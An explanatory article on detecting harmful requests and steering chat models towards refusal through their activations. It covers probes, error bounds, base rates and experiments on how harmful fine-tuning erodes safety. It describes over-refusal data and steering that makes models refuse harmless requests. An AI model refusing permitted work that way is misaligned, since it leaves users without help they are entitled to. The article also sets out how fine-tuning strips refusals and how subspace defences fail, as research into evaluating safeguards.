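# Limits of activation-based harmfulness detection and steering when safe and unsafe requests overlap

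## How detectors and steering vectors use a model's activations

A language model is a program that continues text, and a chat model is a language model trained further to answer users. Developers generally want chat models to help with ordinary requests and refuse dangerous ones, such as requests for help building a weapon. While a chat model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information about whether the request is harmful. Two kinds of safety method use this information. A detector reads the activations and flags requests that score as harmful. A steering vector changes the activations while the model runs, making the model more likely to refuse. Both methods take much less computation than retraining a model, but they need harmful and harmless requests to produce different activations. These requests often do, but the methods have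 trouble with requests that are similar in wording or subject and differ only in whether a model should help.

### One request through a chat model

A programmer whose program has hung might ask a model, "How can I kill a Python process?" Software around the model first wraps the question in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the answer should start. The software then splits the resulting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

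Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the position's current vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. Here, an activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of these tokens as the first token of the answer, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

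Position matters because an activation in such a model can depend only on the text up to that point. The activation at the word "kill" cannot depend on "Python process", which comes later. An activation can reflect the whole request only from the request's last word onwards. The chat template places a few tokens between that word and the start of the answer, and many detectors and steering methods read the residual stream at those tokens.

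### Reading an activation

The most common detector is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes a typical one. Tsatsos ran a model on 450 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, recorded the residual stream at one layer, averaged it over the last eight tokens of each prompt, and fitted a logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no label. The probe's score for a new prompt is w · x + b, where x is the (rescaled) activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant offset. The weights w define a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the score depends only on how far the activation lies along that direction, so changes at right angles to it have no effect.

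An operator turns scores into decisions by choosing a threshold and flagging requests that score above it. For logistic regression, the default threshold is zero, where the estimated probability of "unsafe" is one half. With a higher threshold, the detector flags fewer harmless requests but misses more harmful ones.

A difference-in-means direction is simpler still, since it involves no fitting. One runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages each set's activations at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. If activations had only two numbers, and the harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. Projecting a new activation onto this direction gives a score that one can compare with a threshold, as with a probe.

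The subtraction captures every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the harmful prompts also contain more violent words, the direction will partly track violent words. The direction can also mix harmfulness with refusal, because a well-behaved model refuses nearly every blatantly harmful prompt and answers nearly every innocuous one. Researchers distinguish a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the request is harmful, from a refusal direction, which makes the model more or less likely to refuse when its activations are shifted along it. Comparing two such sets of prompts cannot separate these directions.

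### Adding a vector

Activation steering goes beyond reading. The basic rule is

h′ = h + αr

where h is the activation that the model has computed, r is a direction, α is a number that sets the strength, and h′ is the activation that the later layers receive in place of h. When r has length one, the rule raises the activation's score along r by exactly α and leaves everything at right angles to r as it was. A harmless request moves just as far as a harmful one. Selective steering, a later refinement, makes the strength or the direction depend on the input.

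The historical starting point for steering towards refusal is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters (a model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts). For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at each layer and at each template token after the request, and kept the one that performed best on held-out prompts. They found that this single direction largely governed whether the model refused. When they added it to the activations, a model refused even a harmless question about yoga. This is stronger evidence than a probe can offer, because it shows that changing the activations changes what the model does, while a probe shows only that information about harm is present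 in them. But the yoga example also shows a risk of steering, since the vector caused a refusal when nothing in the request was harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, these directions were distinct, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 between any two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them increased refusals in much the same way, including on harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

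The same experiments show how much steering depends on the choice of α. Joad and colleagues used a strength of 100 at layer 20 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 at layer 16 for Llama-3-8B. These figures are not comparable because α is measured in units of the model's own activations, whose typical size varies between models. For each model, they tried several values and chose the smallest that raised refusals of harmful prompts to at least 90% while keeping refusals of harmless prompts under a set limit. Before anyone tests the method, somebody has to set that limit and so judge how much loss of usefulness is acceptable.

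### Where refusals come from, and what later training can do to them

Pretraining on large amounts of text teaches a model to imitate its sources, good and bad. Developers then align the model, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to reproduce good example answers, which can include refusals of harmful requests. Next they train it on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

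Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without the second model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can train on the comparisons directly by minimising

−log σ( β [ log π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x) ] )

Here x is a request, y₁ is the answer people preferred, and y₂ is the one they rejected. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. Training raises the likelihood of y₁ and lowers that of y₂, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. For a harmful request, y₁ might be a refusal and y₂ a compliant answer.

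This formula has no term for activations. Any harmfulness or refusal directions in an aligned model are by-products of training on answers, and further training on other answers can change them.

Companies often fine-tune an aligned model further on their own data, such as support tickets, medical notes or code. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Elsewhere the practice is growing, especially with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service on which customers train models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters on their own data. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content, but it can still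 weaken refusals. Harmful fine-tuning uses data containing harmful requests with compliant answers, alone or mixed into ordinary material.

Much of this training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* to reduce the computing resources that fine-tuning needs. LoRA freezes a layer's original weight matrix W₀ and trains an addition to it, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. The matrix B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so their product is the same size as W₀ but is determined by far fewer numbers. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 addition, in which B has eight columns and A has eight rows, needs only 65,536 trainable numbers. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and matched or beat full fine-tuning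 in quality. LoRA confines the change in each matrix to a few directions, which is one reason some proposed defences try to control which directions those are.

### Measures

Four of the measures below describe a model's answers. The last two describe a detector's scores.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Share of harmful requests that the model answers with the help requested |
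| Attack success rate | Harmful compliance as many papers report it, often on prompts written to defeat refusal |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests, usually ones that sound harmful, that the model refuses |
| Utility | Performance on legitimate tasks, such as accuracy on mathematics or general knowledge tests |
| AUROC | Chance that a detector scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking |
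| False positive rate | Share of harmless requests that a detector flags at a given threshold |

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have a high false positive rate at the threshold an operator chooses. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines attack success rate as the percentage of test prompts that draw the harmful behaviour out of the model, as judged by a classifier. Under an older scoring method that searches answers for set phrases, changing how many tokens the model may generate moved the rate by up to 30%, and earlier papers had used different lengths. Many classifiers also misjudged answers that open with a refusal and then comply. Attack success rates are therefore much safer to compare within one paper, where a single procedure scores every method, than between papers, where a difference of a few points means little.

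### Test sets, and why overlap is to be expected

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, is the simplest test of harm, with 520 short harmful requests. Researchers can send these requests unchanged, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) does, to measure compliance without any attempt to bypass the model's safeguards. They can also rewrite the requests as attacks. HarmBench is broader, with 400 text behaviours and 110 that involve images. A hundred of the text behaviours include a passage of context, which makes the request more specific and its answer harder to find with a search engine.

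*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides 333,963 safety labels for question-answer pairs, across 14 categories of harm. Each label applies to the question and answer together, so a provocative question with a responsible answer counts as safe. Training a detector on the questions alone will therefore give it some contradictory labels, because the same question can be safe with one answer and unsafe with another. The unsafe pairs contain compliant answers, so they can also be used for harmful fine-tuning.

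XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the standard small test of how models handle harmless requests that sound harmful. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, which the researchers made by changing the safe prompts as little as possible. For example, "Kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". In their tests, Llama 2 with Meta's original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. The researchers attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words.

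Because newer models do well on XSTest, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically generated a larger test set, *OR-Bench*. One language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them as harmless ones, and three others voted on whether each result was safe. *OR-Bench* has 80,000 of these prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, plus about 600 toxic prompts for contrast. Across 32 models, rankings by toxic prompts refused and by over-refusal had a correlation of 0.89, so the models that refused the most toxic prompts mostly also refused the most harmless ones. Cui and colleagues estimate that just under 2% of the prompts that pass the vote are toxic. The share is plausibly higher in the hard subset, because models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts.

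The XSTest pair shows why harmful and harmless requests are likely to overlap inside a model. "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" have the same grammar and the same words, including "kill", up to the object of the verb. Much of the model's computation will therefore be similar for both, and a direction that partly tracks violent vocabulary will give both a raised score. The object gives the model enough information to separate the requests, but a detector or steering vector has to find that difference among many stronger similarities. The probes that Tsatsos trained on XSTest only partly succeeded. At their default threshold, they flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset.

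Safe and unsafe requests can also overlap in more than vocabulary. In one of OpenAI's examples of a borderline request that a model should answer, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could ask the same question and use the answer to steal, and the text may contain nothing that distinguishes the two people.

The question is whether anyone can detect or suppress harm through a model's activations without making the model less useful and, if not, what else keeps it aligned when its owners continue training it.

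## What overlap implies for a filter or a steering vector

When researchers report that safe and unsafe requests overlap inside a model, they may mean any of three things:

- **Shared directions:** the activations of both classes vary mostly along the same directions.
- **Overlapping scores:** a detector gives some harmless requests higher scores than some harmful ones.
- **A common shift:** an intervention, such as adding a vector, moves both classes by the same amount.

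None of these implies either of the others, but people sometimes treat them as the same thing when arguing about safety methods. For example, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) concludes, partly from shared directions, that filters are unlikely to suppress harm without a comparable loss of utility. That may be true of many filters, but shared directions alone do not establish it. Overlapping scores do guarantee errors, and applying the same shift to both classes can do damage even when a detector could separate them perfectly.

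The worked examples below use invented numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. They are illustrations, not measurements of any model.

### Why overlapping scores force errors

Suppose a detector gives each request a score s. Let p(s) be the distribution of scores among harmless requests and q(s) the distribution among harmful ones. The operator picks a set R of scores to flag, usually everything above a threshold. The false positive rate is then p(R), the share of harmless requests with scores in R. The false negative rate, or share of harmful requests that the detector misses, is 1 − q(R). Adding the two gives

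false positive rate + false negative rate = 1 − [q(R) − p(R)]

To make the sum small, the operator needs to make the bracket large. Each score in R contributes q(s) − p(s) to the bracket, which is positive where harmful requests are the more common class and negative where harmless ones are. The best R therefore contains exactly the scores at which q(s) is larger than p(s). The value of the bracket for that choice is the total variation distance between the two distributions, TV(p, q), which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. No other choice of R does better, so for every detector

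false positive rate + false negative rate ≥ 1 − TV(p, q)

The right-hand side is also the area that lies under both curves at once. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves this result, a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, for observations of any kind, whether a single score or a whole activation of 4,096 numbers. When the observation is a whole activation, the bound covers every detector that reads it, however complicated. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, applies the same bound to detectors of AI-written text and notes that a cruder score may lose some of the separation in the original observation but cannot create any.

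In the extreme case of overlap, a shopkeeper and a thief type the same question about shoplifting into the same model, with no other context. The model computes the same activations for both, so a detector has to flag both or neither. A better probe, a different layer or a larger model would not help, because the text doesn't indicate which of them is asking.

The bound limits only the sum of the two error rates. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) points out that an argument from total variation cannot distinguish the roles of the two errors. Operators usually have to distinguish them, because refusing an ordinary customer and helping somebody build a weapon have very different consequences. They need to know what fraction of harmful requests a detector catches at a false positive rate they can accept, which depends on the shapes of the two distributions.

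### Two normal distributions

The simplest shapes to work with are two normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation. Their separation, d′, is the distance between the means divided by that standard deviation. For classes with unequal spreads, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) uses

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √( ½(σ₊² + σ₋²) )

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two classes' mean scores along the difference-in-means direction, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations.

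At d′ = 2, the curves cross halfway between the means, one standard deviation from each. A threshold there misclassifies 15.9% of each class. The two error rates add up to 0.32, the smallest sum possible because the total variation distance is 0.68.

An operator who can tolerate only a 1% false positive rate has to set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. This is also above the harmful mean, so the detector catches only 37% of harmful requests. At d′ = 4, it catches 95% at the same false positive rate.

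| Invented normal scores | d′ = 2 | d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on each class, threshold at the midpoint | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Harmful requests caught at a 1% false positive rate | 37% | 95% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| Share of alarms that are correct at a 1% false positive rate, if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful | 4% | 9% |

Total variation (TV) alone would have overstated how well the d′ = 2 detector performs. It limits the share of harm caught to at most 0.68 above the false positive rate, so the detector could catch 69% at a 1% false positive rate, nearly twice what it actually catches. AUROC can also make the detector look better than it is. According to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), the best possible AUROC is ½ + TV − TV²/2, or 0.95 here. The normal scores come close, at 0.92, even though the detector misses nearly two thirds of harmful requests at a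 1% false positive rate.

### When harmful requests are rare

Most people who use a chat model are not trying to do harm. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and an operator runs the d′ = 4 detector at a 1% false positive rate. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

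Axelsson (1999) used the same argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* to argue that false alarms are the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins. To make half of the alarms correct, the operator in the example would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.08%, and the detector would then catch about 80% of harmful requests. Whether it is good enough for 9% of alarms to be correct depends on what an alarm does. If it sends the request to a slower and more accurate check, the operator runs about eleven checks per harmful request caught, which may be acceptable. If it blocks the request, more than ten harmless requests go unanswered for each harmful one stopped.

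The number of false alarms depends on the kind of harmless requests a filter receives as much as on how many there are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of AI agents under an attacker's control, a different task in which the share of correct alarms is calculated the same way. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch about 80% of attacks, it flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. If 2% of runs were attacks, 11.7% of its alarms would be correct when all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. With an attack rate of 0.1% and a mixture of harmless runs, 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

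A value of d′ or total variation describes a particular pair of populations. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) criticizes earlier theory on detecting AI-written text for assuming one known distribution of human writing. Harmless requests don't have a single distribution either. Cooking questions may be very far from bomb-making questions in activation space, while a chemistry student's questions are much closer. Consistent with this, the probes Tsatsos trained raised far more false alarms on OR-Bench's hard subset than on ordinary instructions.

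### Shared directions with separate scores

Shared directions are a much weaker obstacle. In a simple example, each activation consists of two numbers, x and y. The first, x, has mean 0 and standard deviation 10 for both harmful and harmless requests, and it carries no information about harm. The second, y, has a mean of +2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class.

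In this example, the class means along y are 4 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so d′ = 8. A detector that flags every request with y above zero makes errors on about 3 requests in 100,000. An analysis based on energy could miss this separation. Researchers often measure a direction's importance by its energy, the average squared size of the activations along it. In each class, the energy is 100 along x and 2² + 0.5² = 4.25 along y, so over 95% of it lies along x. Anyone who kept only the highest-energy direction of each class would find x both times and might conclude that the model does not distinguish the classes.

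The example shows that shared directions do not imply overlapping scores. It does not show that real models have a direction like y that separates the classes so well, or that developers would easily find one, because large shared variation can distort a crude estimate of a small difference. Suppose a researcher computes a difference-in-means direction from 128 prompts of each class. The true difference along x is zero, but x varies so much that the two sample averages will typically differ by about 1.25 by chance. The estimated direction is then (1.25, 4) instead of (0, 4), and this small tilt adds enough noise from x to reduce d′ from 8 to about 1.3. A classifier that accounts for the spread, as a well-fitted probe can, would give x almost no weight and keep most of the separation.

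There is some evidence that this sort of estimation error affects steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) studied a signal-to-noise ratio: the squared distance between the class means, divided by the two classes' total variance in all directions. (In the example above, the ratio is only 0.08, despite the near-perfect separation along y.) Across six chat models and 38 multiple-choice datasets, seven of them about safety, the ratio correlated at about 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the models' preferences between answers. To investigate why, the paper also used artificial activations whose true direction was known. There, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means pointed along that direction. Together, the two results are what we would expect if noisy estimates produce weak steering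 vectors. However, the link with steering is only a correlation, and choosing between two printed answers is quite different from refusing a request in free text.

The distance between the classes seems to predict steering success only when divided by their spread. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no correlation between steering success and the raw distance, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that d′ along the difference-in-means direction predicted success across 36 datasets. Behaviours with overlapping activations were harder to steer, and steering them pushed more examples the wrong way.

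### Adding the same vector to every request

Good separation helps in building a steering vector, but it does not make the vector selective. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score of its activation along a direction r exceeds a threshold t, so that it refuses if r · h > t. Steering replaces h with h + αr. If r has length one, the model now refuses when

r · h + α > t, or equivalently r · h > t − α

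Adding the vector has the same effect as lowering the threshold by α. It does not change the order of the requests or the distance between the two classes.

Suppose harmful requests have a mean score of 2 and harmless ones a mean of 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses requests that score above 1.5. Before steering, it refuses 69% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones. Steering that adds 1 to every score raises these figures to 93% and 31%. Both rise by 24 percentage points, so the sum of the two error rates does not change.

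A shift of 0.5 would have been better on that measure, with the model refusing 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones. No threshold does better at d′ = 2, and the error on each class is still 15.9%, the same as for the detector with that separation. Adding a constant vector can correct a badly placed threshold, but it cannot improve on the best one.

The larger shift has a much worse tradeoff when harmful requests are rare. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the shift of 1 stops 24 more harmful ones and refuses about 24,000 more harmless ones. This is the reason to steer selectively, as *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does by training a steering rule to have almost no effect on harmless activations. A selective rule still has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If it uses an activation to decide whether to steer, it is acting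 as a detector, and the error bound applies to it.

When the classes are far apart, a constant vector can be larger before it causes many errors. In the example with d′ = 8, suppose the model refuses when y is above zero. A shift of 1 along y would raise refusals of harmless requests from almost none to 2.3%, and a shift of 4 would make the model refuse almost every request. The wrong refusals in the second case come entirely from shifting both classes by the same amount, not from overlap between their scores.

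Real models do not have a sharp threshold, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a softer version of the same rule. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a model represents a concept along a straight line in activation space, and that the log-odds of the matching behaviour rise in proportion to the activation's position on that line. The log-odds are the logarithm of the behaviour's probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Under these assumptions, adding a vector raises the log-odds by the same amount for every input. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about personality, such as whether the model would endorse a psychopathic statement. Their formula, which also includes the effect of examples in the prompt, predicted the model's average behaviour at steering strengths left out of the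 fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. The result supports the general picture of steering, but it does not measure over-refusal because the tested behaviours were not refusals.

The same shift in log-odds can change the probability of refusal by very different amounts. If a model is equally likely to refuse or answer a borderline request, raising the log-odds of refusal by 2 takes the chance of refusal from 50% to 88%. For an ordinary question with refusal log-odds of −6, the same shift takes it from 0.25% to 1.8%. Moderate steering should therefore increase refusals most among harmless requests that already look suspicious, and a developer who checks only ordinary questions could easily miss most of the unwarranted refusals.

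### Where the simple picture breaks down

The threshold argument assumes that refusal depends on a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation (a linear readout), that only one direction matters, and that everything relevant happens at one layer. The one-direction assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. If the readout uses weights w, adding αr to the activations shifts every score by the same amount, α(w · r), whatever direction r has. Many different vectors can therefore increase refusals in much the same way, as Joad and colleagues found.

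The assumptions about linearity and layers are more doubtful. The many layers after the steered one are not linear. For instance, they rescale activations before using them, so the same vector has a smaller effect on an activation with a larger norm. Adding the same vector to every request could in principle affect harmful requests more than harmless ones, because later layers respond to them differently. Only experiments can show whether this happens, and by how much. Bigelow and colleagues also found that their rule fails at large steering strengths, and that steering had no clear effect on some models.

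*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why steering fails at large strengths. As the strength α grows, the added vector becomes much larger than the original activation, and after rescaling only the vector's direction is left. The model's output then stops depending on the prompt, so steering can no longer be described as moving a threshold.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also identify a side effect that the threshold picture leaves out. In a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, steering in either direction makes predictions of ordinary text worse. For small α, the increase in loss is proportional to α², so doubling a weak push should roughly quadruple it. They measured the loss on a million tokens of web text and found the predicted U-shaped curve around α = 0 in all the models they tested. A steered model can therefore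 become less useful even on requests that it still answers.

Nonlinear detectors could help when the classes have different shapes. They would gain nothing in the normal examples above, because the best detector for two normal distributions with the same covariance is already linear. Suppose instead that harmless activations vary only along x and harmful ones only along a third direction, z, with both classes symmetric about zero. The classes share no directions, but their means are equal, and a linear detector that flags no harmless requests can catch at most half of the harmful ones. A rule that flags any activation whose z is far enough from zero in either direction would catch nearly all of them. A constant steering vector would do badly here, because pushing either way along z would move half of the harmful requests towards zero, where the harmless ones lie.

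More context, such as the earlier conversation or what the system knows about the user's job, could help more than a better detector, because it changes the observation that the bound applies to. Schnell notes that additional text cannot make the best possible detector worse, but may not make it better. Combining four independent signals, each with d′ = 2, would give d′ = 4 and raise the share of harm caught at a 1% false positive rate from 37% to 95%. However, messages from one user are far from independent. For example, a thief who poses as a shopkeeper in one message can do so for the whole conversation.

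## Measurements of directions shared by useful, harmful and safety training

A detector may still be able to separate harmful and harmless requests that share directions. Shared directions are a more direct problem for defences that protect or remove a subspace, meaning all the combinations of a few chosen directions. Several defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety occupies a small subspace of a model's weights, and that developers can therefore keep later training out of it or delete whatever falls inside it.

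Ponkshe and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested this assumption on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5. They found no subspace that governed safety alone. Their experiments are good evidence that the subspaces they tried don't govern safety alone, but much weaker evidence about whether harmful requests are distinguishable inside a model.

### Building a candidate safety subspace

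Developers of open-weight models often release both a base model, which has had only pretraining, and an aligned version. Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted the base weights W₀ from the aligned weights W₁:

S = W₁ − W₀

They then applied singular value decomposition to S for each weight matrix. The decomposition breaks a matrix into components ranked by size, each pairing one input direction with one output direction. In the paper's formulas, the output directions of the k largest components span the candidate safety subspace. If U is the matrix whose columns are those directions, P = UUᵀ projects onto the subspace, and I − P projects onto everything at right angles to it.

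Next they fine-tuned the aligned model, which produced a second change in the weights, T. They edited T before adding it back:

- **Parallel projection** keeps only the part of T inside the subspace, so the final weights are W₁ + PT.
- **Orthogonal projection** keeps only the part outside it, so the final weights are W₁ + (I − P)T.

If the subspace governed safety and little else, most of the damage from harmful training would come from the part of the model's change that lies inside the subspace. Removing that part by orthogonal projection would then undo the damage without affecting other new skills. The two controls used the same projections with k randomly chosen components of S and with the top k components of a random matrix.

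They used two measures of overlap. The energy-kept ratio, ‖PT‖² / ‖T‖², is the share of the fine-tuning change that lies inside the subspace, where ‖T‖² is the sum of the squared entries of T. The other measure, mode subspace overlap (MSO), compares two matrices directly. For each matrix, one takes the fewest top output directions that together hold a chosen share of its energy. If this gives k₁ directions for one matrix and k₂ for the other, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the matrices with those directions as columns, then

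MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Each entry of Q₁ᵀQ₂ is the cosine of the angle between a direction in one set and a direction in the other. MSO is 0 when the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other.

Unrelated subspaces also overlap somewhat, so an MSO has to be compared with its random baseline. In d dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d. For subspaces of k₁ and k₂ dimensions, the MSO adds up k₁ × k₂ of these squared cosines and divides by the smaller of k₁ and k₂, so its expected value is max(k₁, k₂)/d. For 40 and 100 directions in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.024. The baseline can be much higher in low dimensions, and for two random planes in three dimensions it is 2/3. The floor and wall of a room meet at right angles but share a line, which gives them an MSO of 1/2, below that baseline.

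### Mathematics and harm in the same directions

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems from the MetaMathQA dataset, and other copies on 4,000 unsafe question-answer pairs from BeaverTails. They measured mathematical skill as accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. To measure harm, they had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers to AdvBench requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

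The energy-kept ratio rose linearly with the number of directions kept, for both mathematics and harmful training and for all three kinds of subspace. Neither kind of training produced changes concentrated in the alignment directions. However, the part of the change inside those directions affected the model's behaviour more than a random part with the same energy. The table gives the results of parallel projection with half the directions kept. "Random half" is the control that uses a random matrix.

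| Model | GSM8K before and after maths training | Alignment half | Random half | Harm score before and after harmful training | Alignment half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
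| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

The paper concludes that the alignment directions amplify helpful and harmful behaviour equally, and so reflect general sensitivity to training. Its figures show that they amplify both, but perhaps not equally. Averaged over the five models, the alignment half produces 54% of the full increase in harm, compared with 30% for the random half. For mathematics, the figures are 47% and 35%. The advantage over random directions is therefore about twice as large for harm as for mathematics, which would be consistent with a subspace that is partly specific to safety.

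This evidence is only suggestive. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the total gain in mathematics is seven percentage points, so rounding alone could noticeably change the result, and harm scores and accuracies are not on comparable scales. Some of the control scores for Llama 2 are also identical to scores from a different experiment, which may be a copying error, although excluding that model barely changes the gaps.

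A bigger problem is that S contains much more than safety. GSM8K accuracy rises from 21% in the base version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 47% in the aligned version, and from 5% to 20% in Llama 2 7B. The developers' training evidently taught these models a lot of mathematics, or at least how to answer mathematics questions, so it is unsurprising that its main directions are useful for learning more.

Ponkshe and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the projections on two Llama models, using safety-tuned versions instead of the developers' aligned ones, and report the same pattern. But the safety tuning was weak, reducing the harm score of Llama 3.2 1B from 4.13 to 3.41, while Meta's own version scores 2.80. Harmful training then raised the score only to 3.79, which left little room to compare projections. They also report that the results held for a Llama 3.2 1B model aligned with DPO.

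The Qwen results have a similar limitation. Harmful training raised these models' scores by only 0.5 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale, so the comparisons between subspaces depend on differences of 0.1 to 0.2. The average score also doesn't show how harmfulness was distributed across the answers. An average of 2.1 could mean that about a quarter of the answers were as harmful as possible and the rest harmless, or that nearly all of them were slightly harmful.

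### Removing directions after contaminated training

The second experiment is closer to what a defender would face. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then used orthogonal projection to remove the alignment directions from the result. Harm and mathematical accuracy both fell as they removed more directions. Removing alignment directions reduced harm about as fast as removing random ones but reduced accuracy faster, so targeting the supposed safety subspace gave no benefit.

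The text describes removing directions by orthogonal projection, but the table for this experiment is captioned "parallel", and its numbers must come from keeping directions. For Llama 3.2 1B, the column for 1% of directions has an accuracy of 14% and a harm score of 2.84, close to the aligned model's 13% and 2.80. The column for 99% has 33% and 3.45, close to the fully trained model's 37% and 3.60. Removing 1% of the directions should have left the model near the fully trained one. The paper shows the results of removing directions only in plots.

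Keeping the alignment directions favours mathematics over harm in Llama 3.2 1B but does the opposite in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the table shows no sign of a reliable filter. In Llama 3.2 1B, the alignment half retains half of the gain in accuracy and 31% of the increase in harm. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it retains only a seventh of the gain in accuracy and 45% of the increase in harm. Small differences are not worth interpreting, because some entries differ between the main text and the appendix. For example, the same Qwen 2.5 1.5B accuracy is 55% in one and 52% in the other.

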